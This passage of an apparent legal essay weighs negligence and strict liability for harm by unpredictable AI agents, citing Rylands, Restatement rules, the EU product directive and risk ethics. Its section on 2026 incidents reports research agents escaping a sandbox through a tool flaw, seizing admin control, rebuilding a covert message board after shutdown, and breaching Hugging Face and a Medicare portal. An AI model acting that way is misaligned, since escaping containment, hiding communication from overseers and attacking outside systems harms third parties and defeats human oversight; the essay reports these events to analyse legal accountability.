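Abungu's weakest claim is that opacity isn't inherent in the technology. Abungu lists decision trees, written rules and small neural networks as more transparent alternatives, but accepts that developers often reject them because they are less accurate or harder to scale. Abungu also describes the choices that produce opacity as the reason the technology works as it does. Nobody has shown how to build a decision tree that can write software or run a customer-service desk as well as a large model. The developer of a general-purpose agent could avoid opacity only by building something much less capable or by building nothing.

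AI companies have also invested heavily in interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a trained model. Abungu dismisses this research as a reaction to problems the companies had already created, and as secondary to their pursuit of performance. But if years of research haven't produced an equally capable transparent model, developers could not have chosen one.

The developer chose to build the less predictable system, and that is enough for the fairness argument, just as someone who keeps a tiger can't complain that it is unpredictable. But the choice doesn't prove carelessness, because people often have good reason to take risks. Suppose a hospital can schedule operations with a learned agent that prevents 30 deaths a year and causes 2 that nobody can explain, or with a rule-based program that prevents 10 and causes none. On balance, the agent saves 18 more lives a year.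 A jury could hardly call choosing the agent careless, although it might blame the developer for leaving out a cheap safeguard, such as having a nurse confirm any change that delays a cardiac patient.

*Haft* gives limited support here because the motel had already broken the law by operating the pool without a lifeguard or a sign, whereas a developer does nothing wrong merely by using a neural network. The precedent would fit better if the developer had carelessly failed to keep the logs that would have explained the accident.

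Developers also make choices that affect predictability without changing the model's abilities. They decide which computers an agent can reach, which actions need a person's approval, who watches it and how quickly they can shut it down. A developer that gives a poorly understood agent wide internet access can't argue that no safer system of equal ability existed, because the same model with less access would have been safer. Abungu's argument is much stronger for these choices than for the choice to use a neural network.

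A hospital scheduling agent can obviously injure patients, just as a badly made car can injure pedestrians. That is enough reason to recognise a duty towards patients, so the proposed rule on duty doesn't depend on the argument about design choices.

### The incidents of 2026

Several of OpenAI's agents surprised the company in 2026. By 16 October, it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

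The most serious known case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a complaint about the attack by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit. Much of the complaint's account comes from OpenAI's technical report and an independent report by the research nonprofit METR.

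OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an internal research model, without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity. The agents were supposed to have no internet access beyond an internal copy of a software tool called Artifactory. According to the complaint, events then unfolded as follows:

- By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the tool to reach the internet.
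- On 26 June, they took administrator control of it.
- On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised tool offline.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests, and agents soon rebuilt a covert message board they had used to communicate.
- On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials to request private data from Hugging Face, then uploaded a malicious dataset that made its servers disclose more credentials.

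The complaint in California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

LASST sued OpenAI on 29 September in San Francisco Superior Court, accusing it of breaking California's computer crime law. LASST wants an injunction and legal fees but no damages. Its founder said the nonprofit sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was taking no action. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

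California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. Stanciuc reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. The state wants an injunction, fines of $2,500 per violation and an order that OpenAI give up profits. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

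Neither case includes a claim against OpenAI for negligence damages. One reason may be that the attack exposed data but injured nobody physically, and courts are reluctant to award such damages for purely financial losses. Abungu's proposal wouldn't help Hugging Face either, because it covers only personal injury. A suit that Florida filed on 1 June includes negligence among its ten counts and seeks damages, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), but it concerns ChatGPT, not the agents' intrusions. None of the three suits has reached trial.

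LASST also relies on a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. In a lawsuit over harm by AI, the law bars anyone who developed, modified or used the system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore can't simply blame its agents. But the wording LASST quotes doesn't make every harm foreseeable. A developer accused of negligence could accept responsibility for its agents' actions and still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected them.

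### When one incident makes the next foreseeable

OpenAI would struggle to make that argument about the Hugging Face attack if the complaint is right that it had already taken a compromised tool offline by 7 July. OpenAI may not have foreseen a malicious dataset, but the danger, described more broadly, was that agents skilled at hacking would get out and attack someone. Van der Merwe and colleagues had given the example of a worm escaping from a test two years earlier. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack the "predictable result" of a company culture that put growth ahead of safety.

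The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint as also alleging that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The number alone doesn't establish how dangerous the tests were, because eighty incidents in a thousand tests would suggest a much higher risk than eighty in a hundred million, and some may have been trivial. But even one serious escape is enough to show that escapes can happen.

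Most of the 19 published cases happened before the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI published them afterwards. They count as warnings of that attack only if OpenAI knew about them by early July, or would have known with reasonable monitoring. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If OpenAI didn't know, a court could still ask whether its monitoring was adequate, since a developer isn't excused for ignorance that results from careless monitoring.

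Publication makes the defence much harder for every developer in later accidents. OpenAI and METR released their reports on 26 August, and a coalition of 15 states warned that similar conduct could put the public at serious risk, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI's response to California may have the same effect. The company said the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That argument might persuade a court that OpenAI was no worse than its competitors, but it is also evidence that all of them could foresee the problem.

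The published cases put developers on notice only of harms of the same general kind. A series of computer intrusions makes another intrusion foreseeable, but it gives little reason to expect that a medical agent will recommend a fatal dose. However, Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards, and advises companies to document how they control risk.

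An accident can be foreseeable without being negligent. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger to third parties. Under negligence, a developer that had taken reasonable care wouldn't owe damages for the intrusions that happened anyway, so it wouldn't need to argue that it hadn't foreseen them.

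## Strict liability for unpredictable systems

If developers were strictly liable, no jury would have to decide how much testing was enough. But courts apply strict liability to activities such as blasting for reasons that only partly fit unpredictable software.

### From a burst reservoir to a two-part test

The doctrine began with *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). Water from John Rylands's reservoir in Lancashire burst through an abandoned shaft into Thomas Fletcher's coal mines and left them unusable. Rylands wasn't at fault, but the House of Lords made him pay. *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026) quotes the case's rule that anyone who keeps a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it at their own peril. The Lords limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. According to Shavell's *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts* (2018),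 courts now take this to mean roughly those that create an unusually high risk.

English judges have since narrowed the rule. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), the House of Lords required the kind of damage to be foreseeable. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), it confined the rule to damage to land and interests in land. This excludes personal injury, so a patient in England injured by a hospital's AI agent could not rely on *Rylands*.

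American courts took the idea further. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1977) lists six factors that courts weigh together to decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. Unpredictability affects some of these factors more than others.

| Factor in section 520 | Effect of unpredictability |
|---|---|
| High degree of risk of some harm | None by itself. Agent B may fail 19 times per million tasks or only once. |
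| Likelihood that the harm will be great | None. An erratic spelling checker does little damage. |
| Inability to eliminate the risk with reasonable care | Strong, if developers can't find the failures before release. |
| Extent to which the activity is not in common usage | Indirect. New technologies are often both rare and poorly understood. |
| Inappropriateness of the activity to its location | Slight. For software, the nearest equivalent is which computers the agent can reach. |
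| Extent to which the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community | Indirect, through the size of the danger. |

Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) reduces the test to two parts. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Location and value to the community are no longer separate factors.

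Risk that reasonable care can't remove is therefore central to both versions, and it is different from unpredictability. If no affordable precaution would stop agent A's well-understood failures, A has as much irremovable risk as B does on average. Blasting can be predictable too. A firm with long records might know very well how often its blasts throw rubble over the fence, and it would still be strictly liable.

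Unpredictability mainly affects the evidence. A developer that can't predict what its agent will do will struggle to show that reasonable care keeps the danger small. But section 20 covers only "foreseeable" dangers, which excludes any that nobody could have anticipated even in general terms.

### Tigers and a circus elephant

Wild animals are a closer precedent because their unpredictability is part of the reason their owners are strictly liable. The Restatement (Third) defines a wild animal as one that belongs to a category of animals that have not been generally domesticated and are likely to injure someone unless restrained. The owner is strictly liable even if the animal has been tame for years, partly because that doesn't guarantee it will stay tame.

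An English court applied this reasoning to an elephant called Bullu in *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957). A small dog frightened Bullu, who chased it, knocked down a booth and injured a performer. The judge, Patrick Devlin, accepted that Bullu was no more dangerous than a cow, but held the circus strictly liable because elephants as a class are dangerous.

A developer with excellent test results is in a similar position to Bullu's owners. The agent has behaved well so far, but on its first day at work it may meet something that no test included. However, legislators and judges put tigers in the strict category because they know from long experience that tigers kill people. A tiger's unpredictability matters only because the animal can do so much damage. "Learned systems" would be a poor category for strict liability, since it includes spam filters. A category of agents that can break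 into other companies' computers would be much more comparable to tigers.

The law on domestic animals offers a narrower model. Under the Restatement, a dog's owner is strictly liable if the owner knows, or has reason to know, that the dog is abnormally dangerous. A matching rule for AI would make a developer strictly liable once it had reason to know that its agents tended to break out of tests. If the complaints against OpenAI are accurate, the company would have met that condition by early July 2026, before its research agents attacked Hugging Face.

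According to a commentary in the legal publication Lawfare, people who compare AI to wild animals avoid examining the human processes that produce it. A tiger's keeper didn't design the tiger, whereas a developer chooses what to train a model on and what to reward. That control is a good reason to keep negligence available alongside strict liability. It also strengthens one argument for strict liability, because a developer who has to pay for the damage can do far more to change the model than a zookeeper can do to change a tiger.

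### When ordinary care would have been enough

In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner gave the best-known reasons for keeping strict liability narrow. In January 1979, a tank car carrying 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic chemical, leaked in a rail yard near Chicago. The authorities evacuated nearby homes and ordered a clean-up that cost the railway about $981,000. The railway sued the manufacturer that shipped the chemical, arguing that sending it through a big city was abnormally dangerous.

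The Seventh Circuit refused to apply strict liability. Acrylonitrile doesn't corrode tank cars, so the leak probably happened because someone failed to maintain or inspect the car's outlet. Care could have prevented it, and Posner saw no reason why the threat of negligence liability would fail to make people take that care. He thought strict liability was useful where care doesn't work and the only way to have fewer accidents is to do less of the activity or do it elsewhere. His example was *Guille v. Swan* (1822), in which a balloonist landed in a New York vegetable garden and a crowd trampled the crop while rushing to help. Nobody at the time could steer a balloon precisely, so more care would not have prevented the damage.

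An agent whose failures nobody knows how to prevent is like the balloon, while one that gets out because its developer left it an exit is like the tank car. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) calls the Hugging Face attack a perfect example for strict liability, because OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. On Posner's reasoning, those facts point towards negligence, since they suggest that ordinary precautions would have stopped the attack. Porcaro's better argument is that guardrails are bound to be imperfect on a complex system that accepts any input, so some danger to digital infrastructure remains however careful the developer is.

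Posner also distinguished making a dangerous thing from using it. A manufacturer isn't carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous after leaving the premises. A firm that sets off dynamite is therefore strictly liable under this doctrine, but the dynamite's manufacturer generally isn't. A laboratory that tests hacking agents on its own computers resembles the firm that sets off the dynamite. One that sells a scheduling agent to a hospital looks more like the manufacturer, with the hospital as the user.

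Proposals for reform differ on who should be liable. Porcaro would consider making the company that hosts a model and the customer who uses it jointly liable, so that a victim could recover the full amount from either. Others would hold only the developer liable, which is usually the only party able to change the model.

### The case for making developers pay

Shavell gives two reasons why strict liability reduces accidents more than negligence does when an activity is dangerous. One is that it encourages precautions that courts can't see. Under negligence, drivers may text at the wheel because they expect nobody will be able to prove it, but under strict liability they pay for the accident whether or not anyone can prove they were texting. An AI laboratory also makes many choices that leave little trace, such as how hard its engineers looked for a failure.

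Shavell's other reason concerns how much of the activity people do. Suppose agent A's developer has taken every precaution that the Hand formula requires. A still fails 10 times per million tasks, at $100,000 a failure, so the expected harm is $1 per task. Suppose also that each task is worth 60 cents to the customer, who pays the developer that amount, and that running the agent costs nothing. Each task then does 40 cents more harm than good on average. Under negligence the developer owes nothing for the harm, so it keeps the 60 cents and goes on selling. Under strict liability it loses 40 cents a task, so it must improve the agent or withdraw it.

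Strict liability sets no standard of care, so the developer decides how much to test and pays if it decides badly. In the earlier example, a perfect test of agent B was worth $255,000. A strictly liable developer would buy that test at any lower price out of self-interest, but would spend nothing on testing agent A. Strict liability can therefore lead to more testing of the less predictable agent without anyone having to measure predictability or write a graded rule.

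Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that strict liability would give developers a reason to look for better safety practices, because they would expect to pay for all the harm their systems cause. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, and a negligence standard would only require developers to follow well-established practices. Weil also thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because judges and juries don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

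Several other writers want to apply the existing doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities to AI. Renee Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) defends strict liability for catastrophic harms from AI, including foundation models. Deven Desai, the business law professor who wrote the article in The Conversation, thinks the doctrine probably fits AI programs. A company that loses control of software it meant to keep in an isolated test environment has let a dangerous thing escape, much as Rylands did. Desai adds that AI companies' own admissions would help such a claim, citing the extraordinary risks Anthropic described when it filed to go public in October 2026.

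The most detailed proposal is a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It would make developers strictly liable when a frontier model causes any of the following, in one event or over twelve months:

- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury to at least 500 people
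- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion of property damage

The bill covers only general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and are powerful enough to cause harm on that scale. It exempts deployers and end users. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that a model "acted unexpectedly", and contracts that shift their liability to customers would be void.

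The bill's tests concern size and damage, so it would treat a predictable frontier model and an erratic one alike. It would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which exposed data but killed nobody. Below its thresholds, victims would still have to prove negligence or a product defect. If a model killed 99 people in a year, their families would face that burden, but one more death would remove it for all of them.

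### Common usage

The requirement that an activity be uncommon is a serious obstacle to applying the American doctrine to AI. According to Shavell, the Restatement treats an activity as common if a large fraction of the community does it, as with driving. An activity that only one company carries on can also count as common if it is pervasive. Transmitting electricity, for example, could be common even in a town with a single supplier, because the power company's wires run everywhere. Courts have treated operating a dam, spraying pesticides and displaying fireworks as common, although they have disagreed about some of these.

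The outcome therefore depends largely on how a court describes the developer's activity. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the activity sounds uncommon. But their products are becoming part of ordinary work, and a court could compare them to the power company's wires. Desai thinks lawyers could make a strong case against "rogue" AI that most people can't get. On that approach, a developer might face strict liability for testing an unreleased hacking agent but would not for selling a chatbot.

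Shavell would abolish the requirement that an activity be uncommon. If strict liability is right for the one person in town who does something dangerous, it is right for each of a thousand people who do the same thing, and there are more accidents to prevent when a thousand people do it. Shavell found no country besides the United States that limits strict liability in this way. The rule first appeared in the American Restatement of 1938, whose advisers devised it rather than finding it in earlier cases. If courts keep it, strict liability would become less likely to apply to a dangerous AI system as more people used it, even if the system stayed just as dangerous.

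### Benefits that developers can't charge for

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would suppress useful AI, because developers would pay for all the harm while collecting only part of the benefit. Suppose each of agent A's tasks also gives people other than the customer 70 cents of benefit that the developer can't charge for. Each task is then worth $1.30 in total and does $1 of expected harm, so society gains 30 cents. But the developer still earns only 60 cents per task, so it would withdraw the agent under strict liability.

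Misuse makes the problem worse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, although the model only taught programming well. In another example, a university carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases and then misdiagnoses a patient. Ramakrishnan thinks the university may properly be liable, but that no court would make the original developer pay unless the developer had some reason to suspect the university would be careless.

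These examples are a persuasive case against strict liability for every harm a model contributes to. They are much less persuasive when a developer's own agents cause damage during its tests, because no customer is involved. A narrower rule could apply strict liability to damage from those tests and leave misuse to negligence law.

Economic theory gives some support for less than full liability for misuse. Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economist Joshua Gans on AI services that help both attackers and defenders. In Gans's model, liability raises the price of the service for everyone. The higher price can reduce wasteful effort in the contest between attackers and defenders, but it drives away productive users. Compensation also weakens defence and raises attackers' profits. The right amount of liability has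 to balance these effects.

Weil replies that the government should reward benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes. In the example, a subsidy of 70 cents a task would bring the developer's income to $1.30, enough to cover the $1 of harm and keep the agent on sale. The developer would still gain from making the agent safer. A negligence rule also keeps the agent on sale, but by leaving the victims to bear the loss. It would do the same for an agent that benefited only its customers.

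This is a good economic answer, though it is less satisfactory as advice to a judge, who can impose strict liability but can't grant a subsidy. Weil points out that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such incentives. That money may not reach the developers whose work benefits other people most, and benefits that nobody pays for would be hard to measure. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger when a legislature adopts it and can set the subsidies at the same time.

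Ramakrishnan's point that dangerous abilities differ by degree also complicates strict liability. A strict rule needs a boundary, and two nearly identical models may fall on opposite sides of it. The model bill's computing threshold is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of an AI model's abilities and does not measure its predictability at all.

### Harm beyond the developer's means

Strict liability works only if the developer can pay, and this weakness matters more for unpredictable systems. Suppose the developers of A and B each have $1 million and no insurance, and that failures are independent. A's losses will usually be close to $1 million, and its developer can expect to pay about $870,000 of them. B's developer can expect to pay about $100,000 if the true rate is 1 per million. If the rate is 19 per million, the losses average $1.9 million, but the developer can pay only $1 million.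 Averaged over the two rates, B's developer pays only about $550,000, although B causes as much expected harm as A. Because its payments are limited in this way, B's developer also has less to gain from a test that would reveal the higher rate.

The most extreme harms would cost more than any company could pay. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil discusses extinction, disasters that would stop the courts from functioning, and accidents too expensive to insure, such as one that kills a million people. At $10 million a death, the damages for a million deaths would be $10 trillion. The model bill has the same problem at the top of its range. A large AI company might well be able to pay $1 billion for a hundred deaths, but the threat of a trillion-dollar judgment adds little deterrence if a smaller one would already bankrupt the company.

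Weil's answer is to charge developers for near misses. In one example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that danger is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

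Even that award might be too small to deter the developer. If the system had only a one-in-ten chance of producing a lawsuit before the catastrophe, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion danger. The award would have to be ten times larger to make up for this, and it is already 200 times the ordinary damages. The US Supreme Court suggested in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Punitive damages also usually require malice or recklessness. Weil acknowledges these barriers, and accepts that the approach would fail if near misses were unlikely.

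Compulsory insurance would address the more ordinary problem of a developer without enough money to pay damages. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models' abilities become more dangerous. A developer could not release a system unless an insurer or its own investors agreed to back the risk. An insurer that couldn't tell whether B's rate was 1 or 19 would have good reason to ask for tests before setting a premium.

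Insurers may not be ready for this role. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas describes the problems of foreseeability and causation that unpredictable failures create for them. Ramakrishnan thinks foundation models are especially hard to insure because the range of possible misuse is enormous. He notes that similar worries led courts to reject strict liability for makers of sound components that other companies built into defective products. If insurers refused to cover a harmless system merely because they didn't understand it, compulsory insurance would work much like a ban.

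Weil also disagrees with van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung about whether the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is a good model. The act made nuclear power companies buy insurance and capped their liability, which left the public to bear the largest losses. Weil thinks a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but not if the aim is to make developers worry about the worst outcomes.

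### The European directive

The European Union will apply a form of strict liability to AI through Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on defective products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*. The directive replaces rules from 1985.

Victims have to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. A manufacturer that still controls the product, for example by sending out updates, can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale.

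An occasional failure doesn't necessarily prove a defect, because people may not be entitled to expect perfection. The EU's Court of Justice helped victims in *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators under the 1985 product liability rules. The court held that if a group of such devices has an abnormally high potential for failure, every device in the group may count as defective, even if nobody has found a fault in it. If courts extended that reasoning to software, a victim might rely on test results for the whole model without explaining what went wrong in a single run. But the ruling depended on how vulnerable the patients were, and courts may set a lower safety standard for a shopping agent.

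The directive also eases the burden of proof for complex products. A court must presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, or if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose. When technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it if the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer may then try to rebut the presumption.

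Unpredictability could still help a manufacturer through the defence for undiscoverable defects. This defence applies if the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. It is harder to satisfy than a negligence standard because it depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on usual industry practice. A developer that ignored a published testing method could lose the defence even if no competitor used it.

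The English High Court considered a similar defence in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), after patients caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus but for a time had no test to show which bags were infected. The judge held that the defence didn't apply to a known risk, even if nobody could detect it in the individual product. By that reasoning, a developer that knows its agents sometimes do dangerous things couldn't rely on the defence merely because it had no way to predict which task would go wrong. It would have a better argument if the kind of failure was previously unknown.

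National laws will differ on this defence, because the directive lets member states exclude it for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest. The directive also allows only individuals to claim, and they can't recover for property they use exclusively for work. A company would have no claim under the directive if agent A or B ruined its goods in the warehouse.

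### Bills in Congress

Most of the federal proposals of autumn 2026 stop well short of strict liability. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that in September senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A requirement to take reasonable steps is a duty of care. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has also floated a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

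Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would expose developers and operators to civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley described it as liability for reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm encouraged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for developers. He also warned that hacking laws written for human offenders may require proof of intent, which could limit their use against AI companies.

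Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. It usually requires that the defendant knew of the danger, or knew facts that made it obvious, and ignored it even though taking a precaution would have been a small burden relative to the danger. A developer that tested its agent thoroughly, found a danger, and released it anyway could be reckless, while one that barely tested a less predictable agent might be able to say it didn't know of the danger.

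## The moral case: imposing risks that nobody can estimate

The law of recklessness condemns people who knew of a danger and went ahead. Someone who never looked for the danger can seem less to blame, although the people nearby may be no safer. Take two drivers. Ruth's mechanic has told her that her brakes have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any trip. Ben has never had his brakes checked. One in ten cars of the same age and model has worn brakes that fail on 1 trip in 100, and the brakes on the rest practically never fail. For all Ben knows, the chance that his brakes will fail on today's trip is therefore

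1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,

the same as Ruth's.

A pedestrian at the next crossing has equal reason to fear either driver. If one driver acts worse, expected harm can't be why. Legal theorists and philosophers have given several accounts of what is wrong with exposing others to danger, and Ben's ignorance plays a different part in each.

### Fletcher on risks that people don't share

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, objected to letting society's overall gain decide whether a victim receives compensation. The alternative runs as follows:

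1. Everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security from risk.
2. People who expose one another to similar risks, as drivers do, keep their security roughly equal, so they owe no compensation for accidents that arise from ordinary driving.
3. Someone who imposes a risk "greater in degree and different in order" from the victim's own takes away part of the victim's equal share.
4. That person owes compensation for any injury the risk causes, unless there is an excuse, such as unavoidable ignorance.

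Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other equally, but a pilot also endangers people on the ground, who pose no danger to the plane. Fletcher wouldn't ban flying, which may benefit society greatly, but would make the pilot or owner pay for damage on the ground. Fletcher (1986) later traced this view to Kantian principles and the cost-benefit view to utilitarian ones.

A badly behaved medical agent endangers a hospital patient far more than the patient endangers the agent's developer. This one-sided risk would give the patient a good claim against the developer, but the claim would be just as good if the agent's failure rate were known exactly. Ruth and Ben are also alike in this respect, since both expose other people to more danger than ordinary drivers do.

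Unpredictability might still make a risk "different in order". Fletcher thought Rylands had to pay for the burst reservoir because it exposed the neighbouring miners to a danger they weren't used to and wouldn't have accepted as part of their way of life. An AI agent's strange failures may be unfamiliar in the same way. But a risk can be both unfamiliar and well measured, like the side effects of a new drug after large trials. Fletcher also admitted that sorting risks into kinds takes judgement. For example, it isn't obvious whether the risks of playing baseball in the street offset those of a neighbour hunting quail in the woods.

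In Fletcher's account, ignorance matters only as an excuse, which helps the defendant. In *Madsen v. East Jordan Irrigation Co.*, a company's blasting frightened the mink on a nearby farm, and the mothers killed 230 of their young. The Utah Supreme Court rejected the farmer's claim because the company couldn't have been expected to anticipate this. The developer of an erratic agent could use the same excuse more often. Fletcher adds that an excuse leaves the victim's right intact, so victims who can't recover damages might have a claim to priority in a public insurance scheme.

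Requiring risks to be equal doesn't settle how large they may be. Keating (2025), in *Reasonableness and Risk*, points out that careful drivers impose equal risks on each other whether the speed limit is 55 or 100 miles per hour. If every company released poorly tested agents that could damage the others' computers, the risks would be reciprocal, and under Fletcher's principle no company would owe compensation unless it was more careless than the rest.

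### Keating on life and limb

Keating therefore adds a claim about how much safety matters. *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (Keating 2003) adapts an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which equipment has fallen on a television technician. Rescuers can save the technician's life only by interrupting a programme for thirty minutes, which would disappoint a billion viewers. If enough viewers would pay a little to keep watching, a cost-benefit analysis could favour letting the technician die. Keating finds this grotesque, because each viewer suffers only a small disappointment and nobody suffers the total.

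The general principle is that people may be exposed to a significant risk of death or irreparable injury only if removing it would put a comparable burden on someone else. Money can't repair such injuries, so whoever creates the risk must treat people fairly beforehand by taking more care than the Hand formula requires. Keating finds two stricter standards in American safety statutes. One requires companies to remove every significant risk, whatever the cost, and the other requires them to reduce significant risks as far as they can without crippling the activity.

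Suppose an AI agent directs robots in warehouses with 100,000 workers and is expected to cause one death. A safeguard that would prevent the death costs $15 million, or 50 cents for each of the company's 30 million customers. If a court values a life at $10 million, the Hand formula doesn't require the safeguard, but Keating's principle does if a 1-in-100,000 risk of death counts as significant, because losing 50 cents isn't comparable to dying.

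Critics call this wasteful, because $15 million might save several lives elsewhere. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, quotes the view that cost-benefit analysis is "the only game in town". This criticism is powerful when a government is dividing up a safety budget, but weaker when a company would keep the money. Keating's principle is also less persuasive if the people at risk receive the savings. If each warehouse worker were offered $150 to go without the safeguard, some might sensibly accept, since a 1-in-100,000 chance of death is worth only $100 at the court's valuation.

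Keating's argument depends on how bad the injury is. Agents A and B ruin goods that money can replace, so Keating would leave both to cost-benefit analysis. When lives are at stake, unpredictability can make the stricter standards harder to apply. In the *Benzene Case* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that the workplace safety regulator had to find a significant risk before it could order companies to reduce exposure to a chemical. That finding is hard to make when nobody can estimate the danger, unless the law shifts the burden of proof to the developer, as some versions of the precautionary principle would.

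However, Keating thinks a risk's significance depends on more than numbers. Fuel-tank fires are about as likely in motorcycle accidents as in car accidents, but Keating considers the danger more significant in a family car, partly because the car's buyers don't expect it. Users' expectations also decided *Green v. Smith & Nephew* (2001), which Keating discusses. A hospital worker who wore up to 40 pairs of latex gloves a shift developed a severe allergy that medical researchers didn't yet know about. Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that the gloves were defective because they were more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect.

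A developer that advertises its agent as dependable creates a similar expectation. But people are let down by the danger, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. The hospital worker would have been just as disappointed in the gloves if the manufacturer had known the exact rate of allergy and kept quiet.

### Victims whom nobody can identify

Under Scanlon's broader theory, contractualism, an act is permissible only if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. Contractualists compare complaints one at a time, so the complaints of a billion disappointed viewers can't be added together to outweigh the technician's. They disagree about how to weigh a complaint when harm is only possible. Ex ante contractualists weigh it in proportion to the chance of harm at the time of the decision. Ex post contractualists consider the harm that the eventual victim will suffer, and Rüger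 defends their approach in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, offers a different version of the ex ante view, in which the source of the uncertainty matters. In an example from the philosopher Michael Otsuka, a government can avert a disaster in two ways. One will cause a known man to lose his leg. The other will spread dust over 40 million Californians and kill exactly one of them, a person with a genetic predisposition whom nobody can identify in time. Steuwer argues that this person has a complaint against certain death, even though each Californian appears to face a risk of only 1 in 40 million. In another version, the victim is determined by a roulette wheel, and so by genuine chance. Before the wheel spins, no particular person is certain to die, so each person's complaint is tiny. Steuwer would allow the government to endanger the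 Californians in the roulette case but not in the dust case.

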